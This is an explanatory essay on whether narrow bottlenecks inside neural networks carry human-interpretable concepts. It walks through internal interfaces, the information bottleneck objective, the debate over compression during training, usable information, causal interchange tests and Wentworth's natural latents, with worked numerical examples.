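# Do narrow information bottlenecks inside neural networks carry human-interpretable concepts?

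## The conjecture and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that its builders did not choose by hand. Neural networks can translate languages, prove theorems and beat every human at chess, but their builders mostly cannot explain how a network gets from an input to its output. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain this. One conjecture in the field is that where two parts of a network can exchange only a little information, what passes between them will be concepts that people recognise, such as the colour of an object or the safety of a king on a chessboard.

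### Networks, boundaries and bits

A neural network computes with weights, which stay fixed while it is in use, and activations, which change with every input. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results are that layer's activations. Each later layer does the same to the activations of the layer before it, often through dozens of layers, and the last layer produces the output.

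A training program sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, feeds the network examples, measures how far the outputs are from their targets, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. Nobody decides what an activation in the middle of the network should represent. If one rises whenever a photograph contains a wheel, that response is a by-product of these adjustments.

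We can divide a network's parts into two groups in any way we like. The connections between the groups form a boundary, which carries all the information they exchange. Many boundaries let through about as much information as was available before them. A bottleneck is a boundary where less information can pass than is available before it. Engineers sometimes build one deliberately, by following a layer of a thousand activations with a layer of ten. Others might form during training without being planned.

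Bits measure how much information can pass through a bottleneck. One bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and n bits settle a choice among 2 to the power n, so three bits settle a choice among eight. The number of activations is a poor substitute for the number of bits, because a single activation stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry up to 32 bits. A code is the mapping from the content of a message to the activations that stand for it.

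Suppose a network steers a car from camera images, and its first half can pass only 20 bits per image to its second half. Each image holds millions of bits, so the first half has to discard nearly everything, and the second half has to steer with what is left. A person doing the first half's job over a bad radio line would probably send messages like "bend to the left" and "lorry close ahead". If the conjecture is right, the trained network's 20 bits will encode similar concepts.

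### Where the conjecture comes from

The idea developed in writing on AI safety. Thane Ruthenis's *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* (2022) starts from the premise that trained networks, like other software, consist of specialised modules, each doing one kind of work. Modules that cooperate need an interface, and Ruthenis used a small example from commerce to show what an interface requires.

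A Customer can provide any bundle of resources, and an Artist can make any sculpture if given the resources for it. The Customer wants a particular sculpture, so it has to send a message specifying which one, and the Artist replies with a message specifying the resources needed. Each side also needs a fixed rule for turning messages into actions. If there are only a few possible sculptures, the two can number them and send just the number, as long as both use the same numbering. If there is a vast range of sculptures that differ in their parts (how many figures, what expression on each face, what height), numbering them all would take far too long. Messages can instead have a slot for each part, such as the first figure's expression, and each slot has to mean the same thing in every order. An outsider who learns the rules can then read any message the two exchange.

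Ruthenis expected the same pressure to produce consistent data formats between modules inside a network. These modules were a world-model (a store of knowledge about the environment), a planner, and a set of heuristics that switch on in particular situations. Ruthenis thought each heuristic would probably learn its own way of reading from the world-model, and so did not predict a single format throughout the network.

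The example of the Customer and the Artist shows only that both sides of an interface must use it consistently. The Customer and the Artist could refer to sculptures by number, and an eavesdropper who heard "1" would learn nothing about the statue. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a description of a network has to be in human concepts for people to follow it, but researchers usually look for interfaces that are merely sparse, with few connections. The conjecture is the commenter's suspicion that a search for sparse interfaces would also find human concepts at them. The commenter called the reasoning behind it hand-wavy and proposed formalising it as a research milestone. The reasoning relied on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world has high-level summaries which many different minds and machines would learn to use.

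In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (February 2023), John Wentworth, the main proponent of that hypothesis, gave a reason to expect such a match. Wentworth argued that if long channels inside a network are hard to open during training, the few that do open will carry only information that matters at a distance in the outside world. Wentworth called this a "mental model and intuitive story", which fairly described the conjecture's standing at the time.

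### Four claims that can fail separately

*Natural Abstractions*, a critical survey of Wentworth's programme, took the parent hypothesis apart into subclaims, because readers kept running together things that could be true or false independently. The conjecture about bottlenecks needs the same treatment. It contains four claims:

1. Trained networks have narrow boundaries.
2. What crosses a narrow boundary reflects structure in the world, as opposed to accidents of training.
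3. That structure coincides with human concepts.
4. The code is readable, with one concept to each unit (a single activation) or each direction (a fixed weighted sum of activations).

Trained networks may not have narrow boundaries between their parts. One reader of Ruthenis's essay, who had spent five years reading the source code of a MySQL database engine, thought that working software normally lacks clear module boundaries. The reader's example was a single function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables, runs inside almost every query, and had been under pressure to perform for 20 years. The reader argued that evolution and training also take the easiest hack available, so a network will connect a neuron to any other neuron that supplies useful bits. Another commenter replied that the function is fairly modular, because its own comments divide it into five phases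 and its conditions each test only a handful of the hundreds of variables. The two disagree partly about what "modular" means, and their evidence comes from code that people wrote, so whether trained networks have narrow boundaries still has to be measured.

A narrow boundary could also carry useless information. Wentworth raised the case of two channels that depend on the same parameters, where training that strengthens the useful channel also strengthens the other, whatever it carries.

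A network may also learn real structure for which people have no concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, each containing many concepts that the other lacks. Their example of a machine concept that people lack comes from AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, and its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players, and AlphaGo won the game. AlphaGo was presumably responding to some pattern on the board, and Hewitt and colleagues wrote nine years later that people still did not understand it. The paper assumes that the two sets differ, so it illustrates how the match with human concepts could fail but does not establish how often it does.

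Whether the code is readable is a separate question, because a network can transmit an ordinary concept in a form that hides it. Take a gear, an example from *Natural Abstractions*, and let s be its speed of rotation and t its temperature, each on a suitable scale. Suppose that two activations cross a boundary, one equal to s + t and the other to s − t. Both concepts can be recovered, since half the sum of the activations is s and half their difference is t. But neither activation alone tracks anything a person would name, so someone inspecting individual units would miss the two concepts, even though they could find both by trying the right directions.

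Reading along a single direction can also fail to recover a simple concept. *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* describes two electronic components in series, trained together to output the same logical bit they receive. The voltage between them can take any value that produces the right output. In one permitted arrangement, voltages below 0.5 or above 4.6 stand for 0, and voltages from 2.6 to 3.8 stand for 1. The voltage encodes a single bit that anyone can understand, but no rule of the form "higher means 1" can read it, because 0 sits at both ends of the scale. The post's guess is that training tends towards whichever arrangement the largest number of parameter settings can produce. That might favour simple codes, but ease of reading is not part of the criterion. Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions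 overlap, which is called superposition.

### What counts as a human-interpretable concept

Much of the disagreement over the conjecture depends on how broadly "concept" is defined. Here a human-interpretable concept is a distinction that people can apply consistently and that they either already use or can learn from examples. This definition allows degrees of interpretability.

The easiest grade covers concepts that already have names. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could recover concepts such as control of the centre and knight outposts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. For comparison, random guessing on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question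 scores 50%. These deeper layers also drive the network's strong play. Lomasov and colleagues call the representations there alien, but the low accuracy shows only that the named concepts are no longer easy to recover, not whether a person could learn whatever replaced them.

An activation that closely matches a named concept may still differ from it. Researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would coin a new word for it, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from what people mean by sentiment, in ways no one has yet worked out.

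An unfamiliar encoding is a code that works for the network but matches no distinction people use. Some unfamiliar encodings can be taught, and these form a middle grade, unnamed but learnable. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) treat a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be taught, and they tested this on AlphaZero, a system that learned chess only by playing itself. They extracted candidate concepts from its activations, chose chess positions that exemplified them, and gave these to four grandmasters to study. The teaching worked, and Hewitt and colleagues describe the concepts as "alien, but learnable". The sample was very small, and the grandmasters were about the best students available, each having held a world title of some kind, so "learnable" here means only that at least some people can learn the concepts.

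Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* lists an earlier network, trained on almost 1.8 million images, that scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to find retinal features that distinguish the sexes, then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists performed at chance, no better than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards, they improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect for a training study. They had learned to see a difference in the eye that had no name, although the categories it separates, "male" and "female", are familiar.

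The grade beyond these contains concepts that people cannot learn. It is hard to show that a concept belongs here, because people may fail to learn it only because it was taught badly. Hewitt and colleagues suggest as candidates the tiny changes to an input, such as one meaningless word added to a prompt, that completely change a network's response for reasons no person can follow. *Natural Abstractions* includes the subclaim that any general-purpose mind, human or artificial, can in principle learn every natural abstraction, just as someone who has never seen snow picks up the concept after a few snowfalls. If that is true, this grade would be almost empty. The survey makes an exception for abstractions too detailed to fit in a human head, which could include many of the abstractions in a very large network.

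### Why the answer matters

Ruthenis compared interpretability to working out what a set of unknown programs does. If the programs are in a familiar language, we can read them. If someone produced them by scrambling machine code at random until it worked, each program is very hard to understand, and the effort spent on one barely helps with the next. If they are all in the same unfamiliar language, learning it is hard, but after that we can read every program. Networks with consistent internal formats would be like the programs in this third case. If the formats also carried human concepts, much of the language would already be familiar.

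If the conjecture is true, researchers would therefore know where to look and where to edit. Changing a network's weights to alter one behaviour tends to disturb others, but Ruthenis argued that a channel that exists to carry messages between two parts should respond to changes in predictable ways. Researchers could read a plan at the boundary between the parts, or replace it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that looking inside models might make it possible to block every jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). He also notes that the law keeps opaque models out of some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, by requiring an explanation.

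Some of this value would remain even if the concepts were not human-interpretable. In *Research agenda*, Erik Jenner (2023) looks for simplified descriptions of what networks compute and leaves open whether the most useful ones will be easy for people to understand. A monitor that checks whether a network handles a new input by the same mechanism as earlier ones needs a stable description of that mechanism, but people don't need to be able to read the description.

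## How narrowness and content are measured

Researchers call a boundary narrow if it has few dimensions (activations), passes few bits, lets only a few of its units be active at once, or adds noise to whatever crosses it. The table gives the most information that some example boundaries could carry.

| Boundary | Calculation | Most it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| One token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000 | log₂ 100,000 | about 16.6 bits |
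| 64 noisy activations, with a signal variance 15 times the noise variance | 64 × ½ log₂(1 + 15) | 128 bits |
| 32 active units out of 16,384, ignoring how strongly each is active | log₂ of the number of ways to choose 32 from 16,384 | about 330 bits |
| 64 activations stored at 16 bits each | 64 × 16 | 1,024 bits |
| One activation of unlimited precision | – | no limit |

The number of dimensions is the easiest measure of narrowness to count but the least informative, because one activation can hold several numbers. For example, a single activation can store both the gear's speed, 0.372, and its temperature, 0.815, by alternating their digits to give 0.387125. Anyone who knows the rule can recover both numbers, and with unlimited digits one activation could hold any finite amount of data. Computers round numbers, so 64 activations can hold at most 1,024 bits. Trained networks probably hold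 far less than that, because layers built from weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions are bad at picking out alternate digits.

A layer with few outputs may also discard very little, because its inputs are redundant. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a simple decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image-recognition networks. In one network, four layers each reduce 1,152 numbers to 128, but the decoder recovered 85% of the variation in one layer's input and only 38% in another's. The decoder generally recovered less when a layer's inputs varied in more directions than the layer had outputs, and this predicted recovery better than the ratio of inputs to outputs did.

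A token strictly limits the number of bits transmitted, because it has no spare precision that could carry more. However capable the networks on either side are, the receiving network gets at most the information of which of the 100,000 tokens was sent.

Sparsity restricts the form of a message much more than its length. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding concepts in trained networks, use sparse codes, in which only a few units are active at a time. If 32 of 16,384 units are active, the choice of those 32 carries about twenty times as many bits as a token. If each active unit can also take one of 256 strengths, that adds 256 bits.

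Noise limits how many bits activations can carry, even when their precision is unlimited. If two values are closer together than the typical size of the noise, the receiving side cannot reliably tell them apart. Noise would erase the later digits of 0.387125, and with them most of the information the digit trick had stored.

### The information bottleneck objective

These ceilings show how much could cross a boundary. The information bottleneck (IB) is a way to work out what should cross, given a task. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted the shortest code for one signal that keeps as much as possible of what it reveals about another, such as what a picture of a face reveals about the person's name. For an input X, a target Y and a code Z, the objective is to choose the code that minimises

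I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The mutual information I(X;Z) is the average number of bits you learn about the input by seeing the code. It equals H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X) is your uncertainty about the input in bits and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains after you see the code. I(Z;Y) is the average number of bits the code gives you about the target. The objective penalizes I(X;Z) and rewards I(Z;Y), and β sets how many extra bits about the input are worth accepting for one more bit about the target.

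Suppose that X is a card drawn from a pack of 52 and Y is its colour, red or black. A code that identifies the card takes 5.7 bits, one that identifies the suit takes 2 bits, and one that identifies the colour takes 1 bit. All three are sufficient because each keeps the full one bit of information about the colour, but only the colour code is also minimal. With β at 3, the three codes score 2.7, −1 and −2, so the colour code has the lowest and therefore best score. With β below 1, no code scores lower than sending nothing, which scores 0.

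The winning code carries a human concept here because the target was one. If Y had been membership of an arbitrary list of 26 cards, the best code would have transmitted membership of that list, at the same cost of one bit. The general solution works the same way:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

Here D measures how much predictions about the target Y from the input x differ from those based on the codeword z. Two inputs tend to share a codeword if they imply the same things about Y, however different they look. Whether the code matches human concepts therefore depends on the target. A network trained to predict something that people have no concept for may need a code that doesn't match any human concept.

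Limiting mutual information also doesn't make a code readable, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding, such as swapping the codewords around or replacing two activations with their sum and difference. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) accepted this consequence in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, where they treated each layer as a single variable and called the interpretation of a single neuron "practically meaningless".

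Calculating I(X;Z) for a large network is usually infeasible. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and colleagues replaced it with something that ordinary training can handle, and the replacement depends on noise. For each activation, the sending half of the network computes a mean μ and a spread σ. What crosses the boundary is

z = μ + ση

where η is a fresh random number from the standard bell curve. Training then minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for every activation, which for a bell curve is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), scaled by a constant. (That constant is also usually written β, but here a larger β means stronger compression.)

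If an activation always has μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero and the receiving half gets pure noise. Sending a fairly precise value, such as μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, incurs a penalty of about 5.5 bits. The average penalty is never smaller than I(X;Z), so reducing it also lowers the maximum amount of information that can cross. Because η comes from outside the network, the training program can still calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the error, which it needs to adjust the weights. Researchers have since applied the IB objective to the colour words of human languages, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds it to networks trained with labelled concepts.

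### Does training compress by itself?

The variational method forces a network to compress. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that ordinary training also compresses, even without an explicit objective to do so. If they were right, narrow boundaries would be common in trained networks, as the conjecture requires.

Their networks learned to give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 4,096 patterns of twelve binary digits. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2, and each unit used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To measure information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each activation fell into. The layers gained information about the answer in a short first phase of training, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase.

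Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute this loss to randomness in training. Each step uses only a sample of the examples, and chance differences between samples push the weights in different directions. *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning*, in Quanta Magazine, illustrates this with dog photographs, some of which have houses in the background. Because other photographs have no house, the network can "forget" the link between houses and dogs. Tishby called forgetting "the most important part of learning," and the two researchers believed that this compression largely explained why networks do well on inputs they have never seen.

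In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more widely used function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The second phase disappeared, and information about the input only rose.

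As the weight of a single tanh unit grows during training, its outputs pile up near −1 and 1. Almost all of them then land in the two end bins, so the measured information falls towards one bit. Positive ReLU outputs keep spreading out instead. Saxe and colleagues also found just as much compression when every training step used all the examples, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression. Some networks that did not compress still did well on new inputs.

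One of their results was more favorable to the theory. When only some of the inputs mattered for the task, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant ones. This happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase, and the layers' total information about the input could still increase. So training can discard what a task does not need without making a boundary narrow overall.

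In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) found that different inputs almost always produce different activations in a noiseless network with an activation function like tanh. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between the input and any layer is therefore infinite. If the inputs are 4,096 equally likely patterns, it is 12 bits in every layer throughout training, even in the layer with two units. The rise and fall in the 2017 experiment therefore came from how the activations were binned. With narrow enough bins, the curves flatten out at 12 bits.

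Goldfeld and colleagues then added noise inside the network itself. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors on held-out images with or without a little noise, and only heavy noise made it much less accurate. With noise, the mutual information is finite and roughly equals the logarithm of the number of clusters of activations that can still be told apart. Suppose eight equally likely inputs start out well separated, which gives three bits. If training draws them into two tight clusters of four, about one bit remains. In their experiments, information fell when inputs of the same class clustered together, and the same clusters formed in networks without noise. The 2017 experiment had therefore detected a real effect of training, which brings inputs with the same answer closer together, but without noise this clustering does not mean that fewer bits pass through.

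Later research has mostly changed the networks or the measure. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) bases its measure on the extra predictive power that inputs have together, and finds compression in many cases where the standard measure shows none. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem of infinite information by training 375 networks whose activations take only two values. They often saw compression late in training, but more compressed networks did not consistently do better on new data.

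The best recent evidence for the theory comes from language models. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) found that models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters first gained information and then slowly compressed it, as the theory predicts, while a 1-billion-parameter model did not go on to compress. Across 47 models, those that kept more information about the coming text for each bit they kept about the preceding text tended to score higher on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

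Conklin and colleagues estimate information by comparing each activation vector with a set of random reference directions. This blurs the activations, as the bins did in 2017, but the blur plays no part in how the model works. They say that their figures are for comparing models, not for estimating the true totals. Their results make it more likely that large models organise information efficiently, but they do not show that any boundary inside a model passes only a few bits.

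### Usable information

The same difficulty affects the argument for the conjecture. Wentworth's essay on scarce channels assumes that a network with random weights discards nearly all information by default. Erik Jenner replied with a counterexample, a network whose layers are all the same size and whose nonlinear functions are reversible. A random square matrix of weights is invertible with probability one, so the input can be computed exactly from the output, and by the standard measure the untrained network keeps all the information in its input.

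Jenner concluded that the information gets through but is not easy to use. Wentworth thought this was "probably basically correct" and suggested saving the argument another way, by treating the weights as unknown. Inferring a random network's input from its output would be much harder without knowing its weights. Wentworth conceded that this approach might be impractical to compute.

The counterexample has a parallel in transformers, the design behind today's language models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that when training begins, different inputs to a transformer almost surely give different activations in every layer. This result assumes exact arithmetic, which real computers lack. Such a network might therefore have no bottlenecks if we measure them by mutual information alone.

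Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's abilities into account. First choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear ones. Then compare how well the best member of the family predicts a concept C with and without seeing the activations Z:

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|Z)

H_V is the best predictor's average surprise, in bits. If half of all images contain a dog, the best predictor without access to the activations has an average surprise of 1 bit. If the best linear predictor from the activations assigns 90% probability to the right answer on every image, its surprise is 0.15 bits, so the activations hold 0.85 bits of linearly usable information about whether an image contains a dog.

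Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the cipher. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although no computation can create mutual information. A neural network similarly creates usable information when it turns pixels into activations that make "dog" easy to predict, even though the pixels already determined the answer. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

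The result depends on the choice of V. For a boundary, two natural choices are everything the receiving half of the network can compute and what a person can read with simple tools. A boundary might carry a lot of information by the first standard and almost none by the second. The conjecture is that the two measurements are close when few bits can cross.

Spiridonov and colleagues used a measure of this kind, reconstruction scores, to compare trained layers with random layers of the same shape. The effect of training differed between networks, so training does not reliably reduce what a linear decoder can recover. Larger decoders recovered more from the layers with a real bottleneck, so the scores are lower bounds on the information the layers contain.

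### Four tests of carrying a concept

Measuring how much information crosses a boundary doesn't show what that information represents. For example, someone might claim that the boundary in the network that steers a car from camera images carries the concept "the road bends left". This could mean four things: that the concept is decodable, exclusive, simply coded or causally used.

A concept is decodable if a decoder from some stated family can use the activations to predict it, on images not used to build the decoder, better than it could without them. This is a weak test on its own, because raw pixels would pass it with a good enough decoder, and a layer with random weights might too.

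The concept is exclusive if the part of the code that stands for it carries nothing else. If S is the value of that part, the condition is I(S;X|C) = 0, meaning that once you know whether the road bends left, S gives you no further information about the image. Suppose S is 0.97 for left bends on dry roads and 0.91 for left bends on wet ones. S then also carries information about the weather, which the second half of the network may be using to choose a speed. An engineer who took 0.91 to mean "probably a left bend" would mistake information about the weather for uncertainty about the bend. Because mutual information is degenerate in a network without noise, this test also needs a usable version in practice.

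A concept is simply coded if a very simple decoder can find it, ideally one that reads a single unit or a single direction. If two activations hold the sum and difference of the gear's speed and temperature, each quantity can be read from a single direction, but not from a single unit. If one activation holds their alternating digits, neither quantity can be read even from a single direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can have high mutual information with a concept but little usable information about it.

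Finally, a concept is causally used if it affects what the rest of the network computes. A decoder might find left bends in an activation that has no effect on later layers. To test for this, researchers run the network on an image of a left bend and record the activations thought to represent the bend. They then run it on an image of a straight road and replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. If later layers use those activations to represent the bend, the car should steer left. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this an interchange intervention and use it to check whether a readable algorithm is a faithful description of a network or a "just-so" story.

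The tests support different uses. A researcher who only wants to monitor the car must be able to decode the concept and know how much other information is encoded in the same place. To make the car turn by editing a value, the network must causally use the concept. The readable messages predicted by the conjecture would have to pass all four tests, at least approximately.

### When the decoder is too powerful

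Sutter and colleagues showed that interchange interventions, although they change what the network does, prove very little if the decoder can be arbitrarily complex. In their set-up, the decoder is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, in which some positions are supposed to hold a concept. The researcher swaps the values at those positions, runs the function backwards and lets the network continue. Sutter and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily complex function can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs stay distinct in every layer and that every layer can still produce every possible output.

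They also trained such functions, and the results went beyond the theorem. One task used short stories about two people. For example, Kristi gives a mango to Juana, and the model has to supply Juana's name. The proposed concept was the order in which the names appear. With a powerful function, the interventions gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a simpler task, which asks whether pairs of inputs are equal, the interventions gave the predicted answer over 80% of the time in small random networks. These models had learned nothing about names or equality, so the high accuracy must have come from the function.

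The obvious remedy is to allow only linear functions. In a 410-million-parameter model, these scored nearly perfectly only after the model was fully trained, and their success broadly followed the model's own. This might suggest that the model codes the order of names linearly, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that inference. A linear decoder would also miss concepts that networks store nonlinearly, which other researchers have found, and the bit in the electronic circuit where both low and high voltages stand for 0. Loosening the decoder to catch these would also let it find concepts that aren't there, a trade-off known as the non-linear representation dilemma.

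Researchers who train decoders on activations had already argued for years about how powerful a decoder should be. Spiridonov and colleagues recount that some prefer the weakest decoder, so that any success is due to the network, while others prefer the strongest, because a weak one underestimates what the activations contain. Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest two checks that don't require settling this argument. They tested the powerful functions on names that had not appeared in training, and the low accuracy showed that much of the earlier success was memorisation. They also tracked how complex a function had to be to work perfectly. At the start of training only the most complex ones did, but progressively simpler ones did too as the model learned the task.

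## The argument from natural abstractions

The most developed argument for the conjecture comes from Wentworth's essay on scarce channels, which begins by comparing two groups of people. In a 19th-century family of 12 living in 500 square feet, everyone knows everyone else's business, and keeping anything separate takes effort. Among a few hundred fur trappers spread across half of Montana, getting word to another trapper is slow and difficult. Wentworth hypothesizes that an untrained network resembles the trappers, with hardly any information traveling between its parts until training builds channels to carry it.

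The full argument has six steps:

1. Long channels are costly to form, because training has to adjust every piece of the network along the route to pass the message on.
2. Training therefore forms only the channels that improve the network's performance, and keeps them as small as possible.
3. A channel links two places where the network meets the world, such as two pixels of an image. It improves performance only if the parts of the world at those places share information.
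4. Parts of the world that are far apart share only abstract summaries.
5. The messages that travel a long way inside the network therefore match those summaries.
6. Human concepts are summaries of this kind, so the messages carry human concepts.

Suppose a network generates photographs of beaches. The shape of a pebble at the left edge doesn't help it draw the right edge, but the height of the sun does, because it affects the shadows and colours everywhere. If a channel between the parts that draw the two edges uses a lot of the network's capacity, training should build one for the sun's height and none for the pebble's shape. Wentworth claims that whatever the network sends over long distances will be one of the summaries available in the world, but not that the network will use all of them.

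This argument is about long channels, while the conjecture is about narrow ones. The second step connects them, because long channels take a lot of resources to build and so should also be narrow.

### The Telephone theorem

The claim that far-apart things share only summaries has the most mathematics behind it. In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line. The original message is M₀, and each later version, M₁, M₂ and so on, depends only on the one before. The mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) can never rise from one player to the next or fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Far enough down the line, each whisper therefore loses almost no further information about M₀.

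Wentworth sketched a proof of this result, and Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner formalised it in *Natural Abstractions*. The formal version follows the best prediction of the original message that each player could make:

fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ)

This prediction contains everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀, and by the theorem, it converges as n grows. Players far down the line would therefore make nearly the same prediction about M₀ as their neighbours.

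Suppose the message has two bits, and every player repeats the first one perfectly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time. After one whisper, 0.53 bits of information about the second bit remain. After ten, less than 0.01 bits remain, while the first bit is intact. Wentworth summarized this by saying that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

Another of Wentworth's examples shows that this summary is slightly too strong. Someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first string, with a small random error in each, and throws the first away. They then cut two more to match each of those, and so on. Every copy adds an error, so no step conserves the length perfectly. But the errors largely cancel in the average, so the average length of a distant generation estimates the original length about as well as a single first-generation copy does.

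The theorem also does not show that only a little information survives. Players in a game of telephone who repeated every word perfectly would satisfy it without summarising anything. Wentworth once called the claim that distant information has a low-dimensional summary "basically proven". Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that dimension does not appear in the theorem. Wentworth agreed and attributed the remark to overexcitement.

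Their other complaint was that the theorem describes only an infinite limit. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise would erase the information about that speed long before it reached another galaxy. Most human concepts are similarly useful at moderate distances but not at extreme ones, so a theorem about the limit might leave out nearly all of them.

### Natural latents

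Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work with a finite set of observations instead of an endless line of messages. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas in a model of its molecules. A latent Λ is natural over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, the observations tell you nothing more about each other, so P(X₁,X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ).
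- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

Temperature nearly meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. You can estimate it precisely from either chunk, and once you know it, learning how the molecules move in one chunk gives you almost no information about how they move in the other.

The main theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant variable. The proof is short for two observations, X₁ and X₂, and exact conditions. Let Λ be a mediator and let R be a redundant variable, so that R is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Given Λ, any function of X₁ is independent of any function of X₂, so R is independent of itself. This is possible only if R has a single fixed value given Λ, which means that Λ determines R.

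The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result from the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. By the theorem, the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

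A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. It is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same observations must determine each other, so they contain the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell use this to ask when one mind can translate its concepts into another's. Alice and Bob have models of the world that assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but may otherwise differ. Each model has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

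If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. He could equally use X₂. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observation alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

If Alice is a person with a natural concept and Bob is a network, the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains Alice's concept, but Bob's latent may also contain much other information. A bottleneck could remove the excess. Suppose the first half of a network receives X₁ and sends a message from which the second half predicts X₂. If the message keeps all the information X₁ contains about X₂, it is a mediator, so it determines the natural latent. The shortest such message is therefore the natural latent itself, up to relabelling.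 Wentworth and Lorell offer the intuition that something similar holds for any system that has to predict some observations from others and is "bandwidth-limited somewhere in that process".

### An example with four colours

Let X₁ and X₂ be two patches in a photograph of a painted wall. The wall is red, yellow, blue or green with equal probability. Each patch also has one of 16 equally likely grain patterns, independent of the colour and of the other patch's grain. A patch therefore holds 6 bits, 2 of colour and 4 of grain.

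The colour is a natural latent. You can learn it from either patch, and once you know it, neither patch gives you any more information about the other. A full description of the first patch would also mediate, but it isn't redundant, because you can't learn the first patch's grain from the second. "Warm or cool", which separates red and yellow from blue and green, is redundant but does not mediate. If you know only that the wall is warm, you can still infer from a red patch that the other is red.

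If the first half of a network sees one patch and the second half has to predict the other, the best network with a 2-bit boundary must use both bits for colour. A 3-bit boundary leaves one bit free, which might carry grain unless training penalises useless information. With only 1 bit, the network can at best sort the four colours into two pairs. Three ways of doing this are equally good for prediction, and only one separates warm from cool, so a boundary can also be too narrow for the argument to work.

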